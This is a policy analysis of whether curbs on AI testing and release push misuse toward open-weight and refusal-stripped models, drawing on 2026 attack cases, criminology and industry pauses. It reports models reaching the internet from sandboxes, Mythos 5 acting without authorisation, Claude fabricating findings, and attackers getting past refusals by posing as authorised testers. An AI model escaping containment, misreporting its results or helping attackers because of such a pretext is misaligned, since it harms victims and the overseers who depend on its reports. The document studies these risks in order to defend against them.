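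People no longer have to run an unguarded model themselves to use one. In September 2026, Abliteration.ai began offering "abliterated" models, which have had their refusals removed, through a web browser, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. They include a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The company says that defenders need to be able to imitate attackers. Andrew Yoon of CivAI compared such models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Unlike a copy on someone's own computer, a service of this kind has an operator whom a government could regulate.

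Removing guardrails seems to work. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark, run by Tech Against Terrorism, that found almost no guardrails left on abliterated open-weight models. It also calls the pilot's results poor overall, so the unaltered models were not a high standard for comparison. Casper reports that offenders already prefer open models for making sexual abuse images of children, because they can run the models offline, where few people have a chance to stop them. The critics' claim already holds for at least that crime.

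Open-weight models can also be good at hacking when skilled people use them. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to help it win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Tenzai is a specialist firm, though, so its win is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same models.

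The best-documented case of an attacker turning to altered models comes from Acronis' *BOSSAI* (November 2026), which describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Commercial models helped build the system but refused to look for weaknesses in targets or attack them. Chinese open-weight models, used as commercial services, also refused, and some of their responses included lectures on cyber law. The operator then switched to abliterated models (altered to remove refusals) on local machines, but these were less effective and short of computing power.

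Acronis confirmed that the operator still breached universities and emergency services and stole medical data. But the agents made many mistakes, gave the operator too much material to handle, and skipped a Honduran military base because they classed it as out of scope. A large open-weight model on rented chips might have done better. At $2 an hour per chip, an eight-chip server costs $16 an hour, which a criminal can easily afford, but the operator would have needed to know how to set it up.

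### How far open-weight models are behind

An attacker who can use only open-weight models has to wait for new capabilities of the best closed models to appear in open-weight ones. In March 2024, MIRI estimated this capability lag at about two years by comparing the closed GPT-3.5 from March 2022 with the open Mixtral 8x7B from December 2023. It therefore expected open models to match the closed models of early 2024 by early 2026.

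Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from late January 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were then about two months old or less. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by about four months since January 2026. AISI's July estimate is four to seven months, for cyber tasks only.

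AISI made its estimate before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If the same lag applies, an open-weight model will match Astra's hacking ability between early January and early April 2027. This may be too soon, because Astra improved greatly on its predecessor in the hardest hacking tests, and a lag measured on smaller improvements may not hold for it. Amodei's estimate from November, that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, would put the date between March and September 2027. His estimate covers Chinese models in general, and he has a stake in how large people think the lead is, but it is the most recent of the three.

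Epoch's general figure needs a similar adjustment. A model could catch up with Astra on most kinds of work by early January, four months after Astra's release, but remain well behind at hacking. In a summer editorial in Mint, The Economist predicted that Chinese developers would take longer than usual to match Mythos, because they have fewer chips and US companies are cracking down on distillation. It expected these obstacles to delay them by "months, or a year at most". It seems reasonable to plan for a lag of four to twelve months, and to expect hacking and other specialised abilities to take longer than general ones.

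The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 in capability but far behind in safety. When such a model catches up with a closed one, attackers get the closed model's capability without most of its protections. How much defenders can do before then depends on whether anyone has told them what to expect.

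Governments could try to stop such misuse by banning open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expects that they would do so if criminals used the models to cause billions of dollars in damage, so hacking would never bring down the internet. The Economist editorial is more doubtful about a ban, arguing that Chinese developers would still have their own huge market even if the United States enforced one at home. A ban would probably slow later models more than it would limit those already on people's computers.

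### Stealing or copying a closed model

Theft, whether during testing or later, would give an attacker a frontier model with no lag, but no theft from a frontier developer has been confirmed. The known leaks involved weaker models, such as Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model that, according to MIRI, someone posted anonymously on the message board 4chan. A thief would also need the hardware to run the model, and anyone able to get past a frontier developer's security would probably be working for a state.

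Distillation is a less daring way to copy a closed model. It transfers some of the model's ability without its filters, but the copier still has to pay for training and hide a very large number of requests from the developer. Rival AI companies can do that, but a criminal would do better to wait for one of them to publish its weights.

### Getting past the guardrails of a commercial model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, which runs on a guarded commercial model. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them, including major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators got Claude to help by claiming to be a security firm running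 defensive tests.

The campaign is evidence against the idea that serious attackers avoid guarded models. A state-backed group had other options and still chose Claude, presumably because it worked well enough and the guardrails were only a minor obstacle. Because the group used Claude, Anthropic could notice the activity, close the accounts and warn the victims. Nobody could have done that if the group had run a model on its own machines. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything.

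*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by security researchers at Cisco Talos, draws on records of conversations with AI models that attackers had left behind on computers. Most of these attackers also got help easily. Many said that they owned the target or had permission to attack it, and the model went ahead. One person, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hacked televisions, built a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected only after it had delivered the basic tool. Another attacker gave up on a guarded model and switched to an unguarded one, which did the job without objecting.

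Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a case in which guardrails worked better. A Chinese-speaking hacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, experimenting with several Western and Chinese models but relying mainly on DeepSeek. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies, and it disabled an account it thinks was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 believes these controls probably pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek as the most permissive option. This is an inference, because the server Unit 42 examined no longer held the logs of the hacker's work with OpenAI's tool.

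DeepSeek publishes its model's weights, but the hacker used the model through the company's own servers. DeepSeek could therefore have filtered the requests or closed the account, as OpenAI did. Even when a model's weights are public, an attacker may be using it through an ordinary commercial service with weaker rules.

The hacker had little success with the permissive model either. In a session from May 2026, DeepSeek chose its own targets, looked at about 100 of 25,209 Chinese systems that might be vulnerable and found three running flawed software, but got into none of them. The hacker did better by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 says the AI attacks failed narrowly, because of how the targets happened to be set up, and it expects later ones to do better. The agent also accidentally exposed the hacker's entire workspace to the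 internet, which is how Unit 42 learned so much about the operation.

These three accounts differ on how well guardrails work. Talos found that they gave little protection, while commercial models repeatedly refused the operator Acronis studied, and OpenAI closed an account in Unit 42's case. How the attackers asked may explain part of the difference. Acronis notes that the operator never forged the proof of legality the models required, so it is unclear whether a fake letter would have worked. The investigators also saw only attackers who had left their files exposed, and more careful ones may behave differently.

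### The attack on Taiwan

Dream, an Israeli security company, first reported the case that people most often cite as an autonomous attack on a government. Dream found the attackers' working files and published its analysis on 12 August 2026 without naming the victim. The Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese. A day later, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that it had detected AI-assisted attacks on government agencies in July and that the agencies had dealt with them (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

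The Insider's *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов* draws on Dream's report and gives the most precise figures. The archive contained 1,395 files. Over four days, as many as eight agents at a time attacked in 12 waves, using what they had learned in each wave for the next. They broke into 85 staff accounts, 84 of which also gave access to an internal system, and took at least 2,564 records about people. They then began looking for weaknesses at a nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

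The evidence does not establish that the attackers were "China-linked." Dream concluded from the language in the files that the operator probably spoke Chinese, but it did not identify a group. The ministry said only that the attack came from overseas. Chinese speakers live in many places, including Taiwan itself, where the lone operator Acronis described was based.

The attack's autonomy is also in some doubt. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) calls the attack fully autonomous in its headline, but Dream called it almost autonomous, and the ministry said it combined manual work with AI agents. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that "there's still a human in there somewhere", since somebody had to choose the target and set the goal. The agents did choose many of the later steps themselves.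 They also discarded seven of their own false findings, an improvement on the year before, when Claude made up findings.

SecureWorld does not name the model the attackers used, which is the most important fact for the argument about guardrails. The attackers built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw, open-source programs that let a language model use tools and work for long periods. Users can connect these programs to many different models. The hacker Unit 42 described ran Hermes with DeepSeek. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* describes an intruder who used Hermes in July to get into several of the ministry's systems.

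SecureWorld reports that the models behind the Taiwan attack refused at first, until the operators presented the operation as an authorised security test. The models must therefore have had some guardrails, so the operators were probably not using models with their refusals removed. They may have used open-weight models with refusals intact, a commercial service, or both. Better checks on who was asking could have stopped the attack if the models came from a commercial service, but not if the operators ran an open-weight model privately. In that case, they could have removed the refusals if the security-test story had failed.

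Other cases are similarly uncertain. Trend Micro describes a group that broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 with the help of an AI agent. The case shows that agents are useful to attackers, but it supports the critics of guardrails only if the attackers used a model that no careful developer controlled.

### What the known cases support

None of these attackers trained a frontier model. The spies Anthropic described and most of the people in Talos' logs used prompts to get past the guardrails of models in ordinary use. The operator Acronis described and one attacker in Talos' logs switched to altered models after a model refused their requests, and the hacker Unit 42 described settled on a permissive service. So attackers have alternatives to guarded developers, but many have used guarded models anyway.

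This record probably makes commercial models look more important than they are. A developer can search its own logs for misuse and has reasons to publish some of what it finds. When someone runs a model on a private computer, its developer has no prompts to read and no account to close, so investigators usually learn about misuse only when an attacker makes a mistake. The number of known cases is therefore poor evidence of how much misuse involves each kind of model.

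Guardrails can still hinder attackers who build their own systems. Refusals left Acronis' operator with worse replacement models. The setback would be smaller if the replacement were a large open-weight model only a few months behind the frontier. Guardrails seem most useful against people who lack both the skill and the money to run such a model, and in the months before one is available.

### How much AI adds to what an attacker can do

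Access to a model matters only if it lets an attacker do more than they could with other tools, which is called uplift. The evidence for uplift in hacking comes from cases, not controlled trials. Talos found that results depended largely on the attacker's existing skill. Beginners made working tools, but these were limited and hard for them to improve, while experts built very effective ones. In Taiwan, the agents mostly exploited ordinary failings, such as predictable passwords and test functions left in by mistake. A human team could have found these too, though probably not in four days.

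Biology has better evidence, from a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They divided 153 novices into one group that could use AI models from mid-2025 and another that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference to how many finished.

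With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. By a standard calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to about 6 points in favour of AI, and 6 extra points would nearly double novices' success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. No similar trial has tested the models of 2026, so Hong and colleagues' result is much less reassuring about them than about the models of 2025.

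In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5, a newer model, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without its safeguards, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This doesn't contradict the trial, because an expert with a laboratory may gain a lot from advice that a novice couldn't carry out. But Anthropic's claim rests on its own assessment rather than an experiment with a comparison group, and the company had a commercial interest in the model staying below the threshold.

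One source of comfort, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that "most bioterrorists are very bad at their job". If lack of laboratory skill is the main obstacle, the trial suggests that mid-2025 models did little to remove it. A later model that could guide novices through the practical work would change this, and novices greatly outnumber experts. Novices are also the most likely to depend on a commercial service, where they still face refusals and monitoring. A well-resourced group is harder to stop this way because it can afford to run a large open-weight model with the guardrails removed.

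## When a restriction moves risk instead of reducing it

Some attackers already use models that no careful developer controls. This shows that limits on careful developers are incomplete, but not that they only push misuse elsewhere, as critics of restriction often conclude. Displacement is the part of the harm prevented in one place that reappears elsewhere *because of* the restriction. It occurs if, for example, Anthropic closes an attacker's account and the attacker then does the same damage with an altered open-weight model. Damage by an attacker who was using the open-weight model all along doesn't count, because it would have happened without the restriction.

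*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that as capabilities spread, "restricting individual deployments does little to prevent misuse at the system level". That may be true, but a restriction that prevents little misuse doesn't necessarily increase it. If one developer's guardrails block 40 attacks a month while 400 others go ahead with open-weight models, the guardrails cut the total by only 9%, but that is still 40 fewer attacks, unless the blocked attackers find another way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly treats pre-release evaluations and staged releases as a first filter against the most foreseeable harms, useful in combination with other protections.

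Measuring displacement requires estimating what would have happened without the restriction. Suppose a developer tightens its rules and stops 40 attacks in a month, while attacks using open-weight models rise from 100 to 130. All 30 extra attacks count as displaced only if attacks using open-weight models would otherwise have stayed at 100. If they were already growing by 20% a month, 20 of the 30 would have happened anyway, and the restriction displaced about 10, or a quarter of the attacks it stopped.

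Criminologists deal with this problem by comparing crime in the area targeted by a measure, the surrounding streets, and a similar area elsewhere. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for AI misuse, and it would be hard because a model on a private computer sends no records to anyone.

The conditions for displacement exist. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which the safety organisation FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard, reports that safeguards vary greatly between companies and that testers could get past some of them quickly and cheaply. An attacker refused by one model could therefore try another. However, the tests measured the cost of breaking safeguards, not how often blocked attackers tried a second model.

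### A simple model of the trade-off

The formula below is an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not come from any published study.

Net reduction = A(1 − dk) − L

A is the misuse harm that the restriction prevents at the restricted developer, d is the share of prevented attempts that move elsewhere, and k is the harm of a moved attempt relative to the average prevented attempt. L is the harm added because the developer designed its guardrails with less information from tests. The table uses A = 40 and L = 10.

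| Case | d | k | Harm that reappears elsewhere | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0 | Not applicable | 0 | 30 |
| Half move, to weaker tools | 0.5 | 0.8 | 16 | 14 |
| Break-even | 0.75 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Nearly all move, and do more harm | 0.9 | 1.2 | 43.2 | −13.2 |

The restriction breaks even when dk equals 1 − L/A, which is 0.75 here, so it can still reduce harm despite a good deal of displacement. If the restriction caused no loss of test information, it would reduce harm as long as dk stayed below 1. If L were larger than A, the restriction would increase harm even if nobody moved.

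The value of k depends on what attackers move to. A weaker model lowers it, as it did for the operator in Taiwan who had to use less effective altered models. An unmonitored model may raise it. For the same restriction, k may be low while open-weight models are months behind and rise as they catch up.

The share of risk that moves will differ between kinds of attacker. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models the release of open-weight models, not testing, but his analysis of who can find a substitute applies more widely. He assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute for the withheld model. In his baseline, a sophisticated attacker takes 1.05 years on average and an ordinary defender 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders, so withholding the model would leave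 the attackers ahead. Most opportunistic attackers, who have few other routes, would still have no substitute.

In the formula, d would be high for a state agency and near zero for a casual troublemaker, a difference that an average could hide. Suppose opportunists account for 30 of the 40 units of prevented harm and experts for the other 10, and that a fifth of the opportunists and nine-tenths of the experts move. If everyone does as much harm after moving as before, 15 of the 40 units reappear. The restriction fails against almost all the experts but still prevents 25 units of harm, before subtracting any harm from the loss of test information.

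Commey assumed these waiting times, so they can't establish who is really faster. He also ran his model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and keeping the AI model under the developer's control was the best policy in 18% of them. That share was 25% where sophisticated attackers found substitutes slowest and 13% where they found them fastest. It varied much more with the amount of opportunistic misuse, from 2.5% at the low end to 38% at the high end. None of these percentages is a probability, and the overall figure ranged from 8% to 32% when Commey narrowed or widened his assumptions. But in this model at least, the number of casual attackers a restriction stops matters more than how easily experts get around it.

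Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model then takes nothing from the state but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. That loss isn't displacement, because no harm has moved, but anyone applying the formula to a restriction on release would have to add it to L.

### Why testing is a special case

Restricting testing differs from restricting release because outsiders cannot use a model under test unless someone steals it or leaks access to it. So A may be small, and L may determine the result.

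Suppose the public version of a model has guardrails that stop 95% of harmful attempts, and the remaining 5% cause 50 units of harm a year. If less thorough testing leads to guardrails that stop only 94%, the share getting through rises from 5% to 6%. Harm rises by a fifth, to 60 units, so L is 10. Learning slightly less from testing can add a lot of harm when very many people use the public version.

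With A at 2, the restriction would add 8 units of harm if no attacker moved, and 10 if all of them moved and did as much harm as before, so displacement makes only a small difference. The argument that bad actors will go elsewhere matters a great deal for a restriction on release but hardly matters for one on testing. A better objection to limiting tests is that the developer will be worse at protecting the version its customers use.

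This result depends on theft being unlikely or not very harmful. If a thief with an unguarded frontier model would cause 500 units of harm, a restriction that lowered the yearly probability of theft by two percentage points would prevent 10 units on average, enough to cancel L if nobody moved. A restriction might achieve that by taking the weights away from a poorly defended tester, but not if the testers it covers never held them. Some thieves would also be displaced to the developer's own machines, which are probably better defended.

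L also varies between restrictions. Developers might lose very little information by testing inside an air gap that contains a good copy of a network, but they would lose a lot if they were banned from testing with lowered guardrails. A delay that gave testers more than three days with a model could make L negative, because the developer would learn more and build better guardrails. In that case the delay would reduce misuse of the released model even if it prevented no thefts.

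The formula also leaves out test accidents. A rule that added 10 units of misuse could still be worthwhile if it prevented more than 10 units of accidental damage.

### Indirect routes

A restriction could raise misuse even if no attacker switches tools, by changing which companies build and test the most capable models. One version of this argument is that less careful rivals will take the lead. Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*, a software vendor's retelling of POLITICO's reporting, quotes Justin Boitano of Nvidia as saying that if the US slows down, "the rest of the world isn't going to slow down". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that slowing American releases by even a month could erode the country's lead. Nvidia sells chips and Meta sells models, so neither man is neutral, though their prediction about rivals may well be right.

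A restriction can shorten a guarded developer's lead without increasing misuse. Suppose a US developer would release a model in January, and a less-guarded rival would match it in June. If a restriction delays the US release until April, the lead shrinks from five months to two, but attackers still get the rival's model in June. The restriction increases misuse only if it brings the rival's release forward, makes the rival's model more capable, or moves people who would misuse the US model to the rival's.

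A restriction might speed up a rival's progress by sending it customers and money. It might also slow the rival down, because US developers accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models, and outsiders cannot distil an unreleased model. Which effect is larger would depend on how much the rival learns from US models and how much revenue it gains from the delay. If the company that gains business has equally good guardrails, the restriction has not shifted harm to it.

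NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* reports that ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the newspaper Nikkei. NDTV puts the US total for the month at 10 to 12 or more, counting variants and updates. Development continued in both countries despite the calls to slow down. But a new model takes months to build, so the limits that US companies imposed on themselves in August can't explain much of what came out in September.

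Staff and investment might also move. A researcher who specialises in drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities could leave a developer that stopped such tests and join one that still ran them. This would increase misuse if the new employer used the researcher's skill to build more capable models without better guardrails. It would reduce misuse if the researcher persuaded a careless company to test properly for the first time. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers or how much money have left companies because of limits on testing, so this effect is plausible but not yet supported by evidence.

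Tests could also move to laxer firms or countries. In América TeVé's *Anthropic y OpenAI alertan sobre la seguridad de IA*, Andrew Strait, who recently left AISI, points out that AI, unlike restaurants, finance or aviation, has no universal standards for safety testing. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, adds that the companies are promising to write their own audit criteria and choose their own evaluators. A developer that found one tester too strict could therefore hire another. Neither man gives an example of this.

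If testing moved this way, at home or abroad, the main danger would be more accidents. Misuse would rise only if the tests were also less informative or the new tester guarded its credentials poorly.

### What research on ordinary crime suggests

Criminologists have studied for decades whether a burglar kept out of one house will rob another, which they call displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks. They found that displacement was the exception and that, when it did happen, it was smaller on average than the reduction in crime, so dk was below 1. Sometimes crime also fell in places or among targets that had received no protection, which criminologists call a diffusion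 of benefits.

Of the 574 separate checks in the 102 evaluations, about 26% found signs of displacement and about 27% found signs of diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* cautions that the reviewers recorded evidence "consistent with" either effect, so the figures are only a general guide. Later reviews of police work in small high-crime areas reached much the same result. In one, 62 of 78 tests found noteworthy reductions in crime, and the benefits tended to spread to surrounding areas.

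One reason is that moving takes effort. A burglar who tries an unfamiliar street takes on new risks for an uncertain reward. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a study published in 1984, 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

This is good evidence against assuming that every blocked attacker moves, but it is a poor guide to how many would do so with AI. Someone refused by one chatbot can open another in seconds, whereas an offender who moves to a new neighbourhood has to learn it. Most of the research also looked for crime moving to nearby places, while switching models is a change of tool. In the data that Guerette and Bowers reviewed, displacement appeared in 23% of the checks for movement to other places, 33% of those for other targets and 36% of those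 for other times, although researchers seldom checked for the last two. Changes in criminals' methods are the closest match to switching models, but the studies of them were mostly too weak to give a reliable estimate.

A large policing experiment in Bogotá is less reassuring. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that putting more police and city services on high-crime streets had modest effects there, and in most cases crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. Property crime moved most easily, while violent crime may not have moved at all. The 2019 working-paper version ruled out a total fall in crime of more than 2 to 3%, although homicides and rapes across the city may have fallen by about 5%.

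One of their interpretations is that crimes with a sustained motive move elsewhere, but crimes of passion do not. If the same is true of AI, a spy or a professional fraudster would keep looking for a model that helps, while someone who asked for a dangerous recipe in a moment of anger might drop the idea. This fits Commey's division between sophisticated and opportunistic attackers, though nobody has tested it on people who misuse AI.

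### What happened when police closed criminal websites

Online crime is a closer comparison, because switching is easy and distance hardly matters. "Booters" are websites that let unskilled customers flood a target with traffic until it goes offline, often for about $20 a month. In December 2022, police in several countries seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest, about half of those operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that the seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, but the overall effect lasted about six weeks at most. Even if attacks had stayed 40% lower throughout, the seizures would have prevented less than 5% of a year's total. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had little effect.

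Over half of the first-wave sites came back at new addresses, typically within a day, and all of the second-wave sites did, typically within two days. When a site comes back, the restriction has stopped working, so A has fallen, but no displacement has occurred. The same is true when an attacker who loses an account opens a new one with the same AI developer. However, the returning booters had 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before, so much of their former business had either stopped or gone to competitors.

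Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) also found, in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, that attack traffic fell only temporarily after the FBI seized 15 booter sites in December 2018. Vu and colleagues report that earlier operations led some customers to move to other booters. A British campaign of search advertisements had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, police spent a few thousand pounds warning people who searched for such services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, though the effect faded soon after the advertisements ended. Someone whom a warning persuades not to attack has no reason to look for another service, which AI developers could consider when deciding what a refusal should say.

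The strongest evidence of displacement comes from dark markets, hidden websites that sell drugs, stolen cards and other illegal goods. ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, traced Bitcoin payments through 24 unexpected closures, some caused by police raids and others by fraud by the markets' administrators. Five days after a closure, 85% of the expected number of returning users were trading on another market. Total trade recovered in nine days on average.

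The median migrant had also traded about $3,900, roughly ten times as much as the median user who did not move. If AI misuse were similar, counting how many attackers switch would badly understate the harm that moves with them. Suppose half of the blocked attackers move, and each of them had been doing ten times as much harm as each one who gives up. The movers then account for 91% of the harm. In the earlier formula, d is 0.5 but k is about 1.8, even though no individual attacker has become more dangerous. With A at 40 and L at 10, the restriction would produce a net loss of about 6.

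When a dark web market closed, an average of two-thirds of the users who moved went to the same market, usually the one with the most trade. This concentration can help the police. After the seizure of AlphaBay, many of its users moved to Hansa without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring its server. Blocked AI users who gather on one commercial service would likewise leave records that its operator could search, but those who download a model would not.

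AI misuse probably shifts to substitutes less easily than dark market trade does. One dark market sells much the same goods as another, while the best available substitute for a frontier model may be months behind it. Returning customers of a drug market also have a habit or a business to maintain, which many people who try a dangerous prompt do not. But for professional cybercriminals, who already switch tools when one fails, the market closures are better evidence than the burglary studies. The closures are less useful as evidence about restrictions on testing, because criminals were not already using the test environments.

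### Where the virus research went

The US pause on gain-of-function research, which alters viruses to give them new abilities, is a closer comparison for restrictions on AI testing. In two well-known studies from 2011, scientists made bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters say such work reveals which mutations to watch for, while critics fear that a dangerous virus will escape. This resembles the dispute over testing AI with lowered guardrails.

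The pause began in October 2014. The US health department, HHS, described it as withholding federal money from studies that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more able to spread among mammals through the air. Discover reported that the pause cut off funding for 21 studies. Burki reported that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended it on 19 December 2017.

Nobody seems to have measured where the research went. Some of the 21 projects may have moved abroad, while others may have waited, stopped or changed their methods to fall outside the definition. Projects had few places to go, since perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do gain-of-function research of concern, a handful of them in the US, as the virologist Michael Imperiale told Undark for *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Researchers may also leave the field. The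 flu researcher Troy Sutton told his wife during this period that it might be time to leave academic research, according to the NZ Herald, but he stayed and opened a laboratory at Penn State in 2017. His case alone can't establish a trend.

The best-known claim about research abroad is still in dispute. ASBMB, the American society for biochemists, reports that Senator Rand Paul accused the NIH and Anthony Fauci, who led its infectious disease institute, of supporting experiments in Wuhan that broke the terms of the pause. Fauci denied that the experiments were gain-of-function research. Even if Paul was right, the work would count as displacement only if, without the pause, it would have taken place in the US or not at all. A laboratory in Harbin published experiments combining bird flu with a human flu virus in May 2013, well over a year before the pause, so the pause did not cause China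 to enter the field.

The comparison with virus research holds fairly well for AI testing that needs specialist staff, access to an unreleased model and a secure place to work. Such testing also could not move quickly, and only a few organisations could take it on. The comparison is poor for misuse, since a criminal can copy an open-weight model without a laboratory or a grant. The means of control also differ, because the US government could halt much of the virus research by withholding money, while the large AI developers pay for their own tests.

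## What the pauses and suspensions of 2026 show

Between June and November 2026, developers or the US government interrupted the testing, training or sale of frontier models at least five times. Researchers can treat each interruption as a natural experiment, meaning a change made for other reasons that they can learn from. A good natural experiment has a clear start, an unaffected comparison group and a reliable count of the outcome, which here is misuse. Most of the 2026 interruptions have only a clear start. No published account describes an attacker who switched models because of an interruption, but nobody seems to have published the counts needed to detect a switch.

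Most of the dates come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its halt in testing, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its first training pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI on that pause. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports Amodei's account of the delay.

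Outsiders can check little of this. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company also mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

| Interruption | What stopped | Length | What others did meanwhile | Source |
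|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | Use of released models | 12 to 30 June; access returned on 1 July | Open-weight models stayed available | The News International |
| Anthropic's halt of cyber tests | Testing | From 23 July; over by 31 August | AISI tested Mythos 5 online; OpenAI paused some training | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's first pause | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Anthropic paused its riskier training | OpenAI |
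| OpenAI's second pause | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 | The Tribune |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Google and OpenAI released new models | Rojas |

### Anthropic's halt of cyber tests

Anthropic's halt comes closest to a restriction on testing. The company stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and soon resumed the internal ones. Reuters reported that outside tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for what Anthropic called "several weeks". Anthropic has not said which day the outside tests restarted, but it announced on 31 August that they had, so they were on hold for at most 39 days.

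Anthropic used the time to change how the tests work. It now asks outside testers to seal the sandbox so that it connects only to the model, and to check the seal before every evaluation. Before the real runs, testers should confirm that the task has a solution and have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, whereas earlier prompts wrongly said it had no access. A monitor should end any run that exceeds its permitted limits. Anthropic still allows tests that need the internet if it and the tester can reliably catch such runs.

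Attackers had no access to the models under test, so the halt could have increased misuse only if it left a later release with weaker guardrails. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the guardrails were weaker as a result.

On 25 July, two days after Anthropic stopped its tests, Mythos 5 began taking unauthorised actions on the live internet in AISI's exercise. The timing was a coincidence rather than a sign that risk had moved from one tester to another, since Anthropic did not make its halt public until 30 July and AISI had its own reasons for running the exercise. The episode does show how little one company's halt covers. The new rules for testers apply to unreleased models, and on 31 August Anthropic was still writing similar ones for partners who use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

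### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face breach by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, which must have interrupted some tests as well as training. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. The widely reported two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

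OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the largest planned run waited longer, restarting on 28 August, and that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. The added safety measures also required ongoing computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model took roughly 20% as much as running it.

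The second pause has also ended. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, which means it began on 20 September, so NDTV's date is probably missing a digit.

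OpenAI had to do extensive testing before it could end the second pause. It had teams of AI agents attack its sandboxes, and the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed what they found before it restarted training. A rule that banned every test with a dangerous model would have prevented this testing, and OpenAI would have had to resume with the flaws unfixed or not resume at all.

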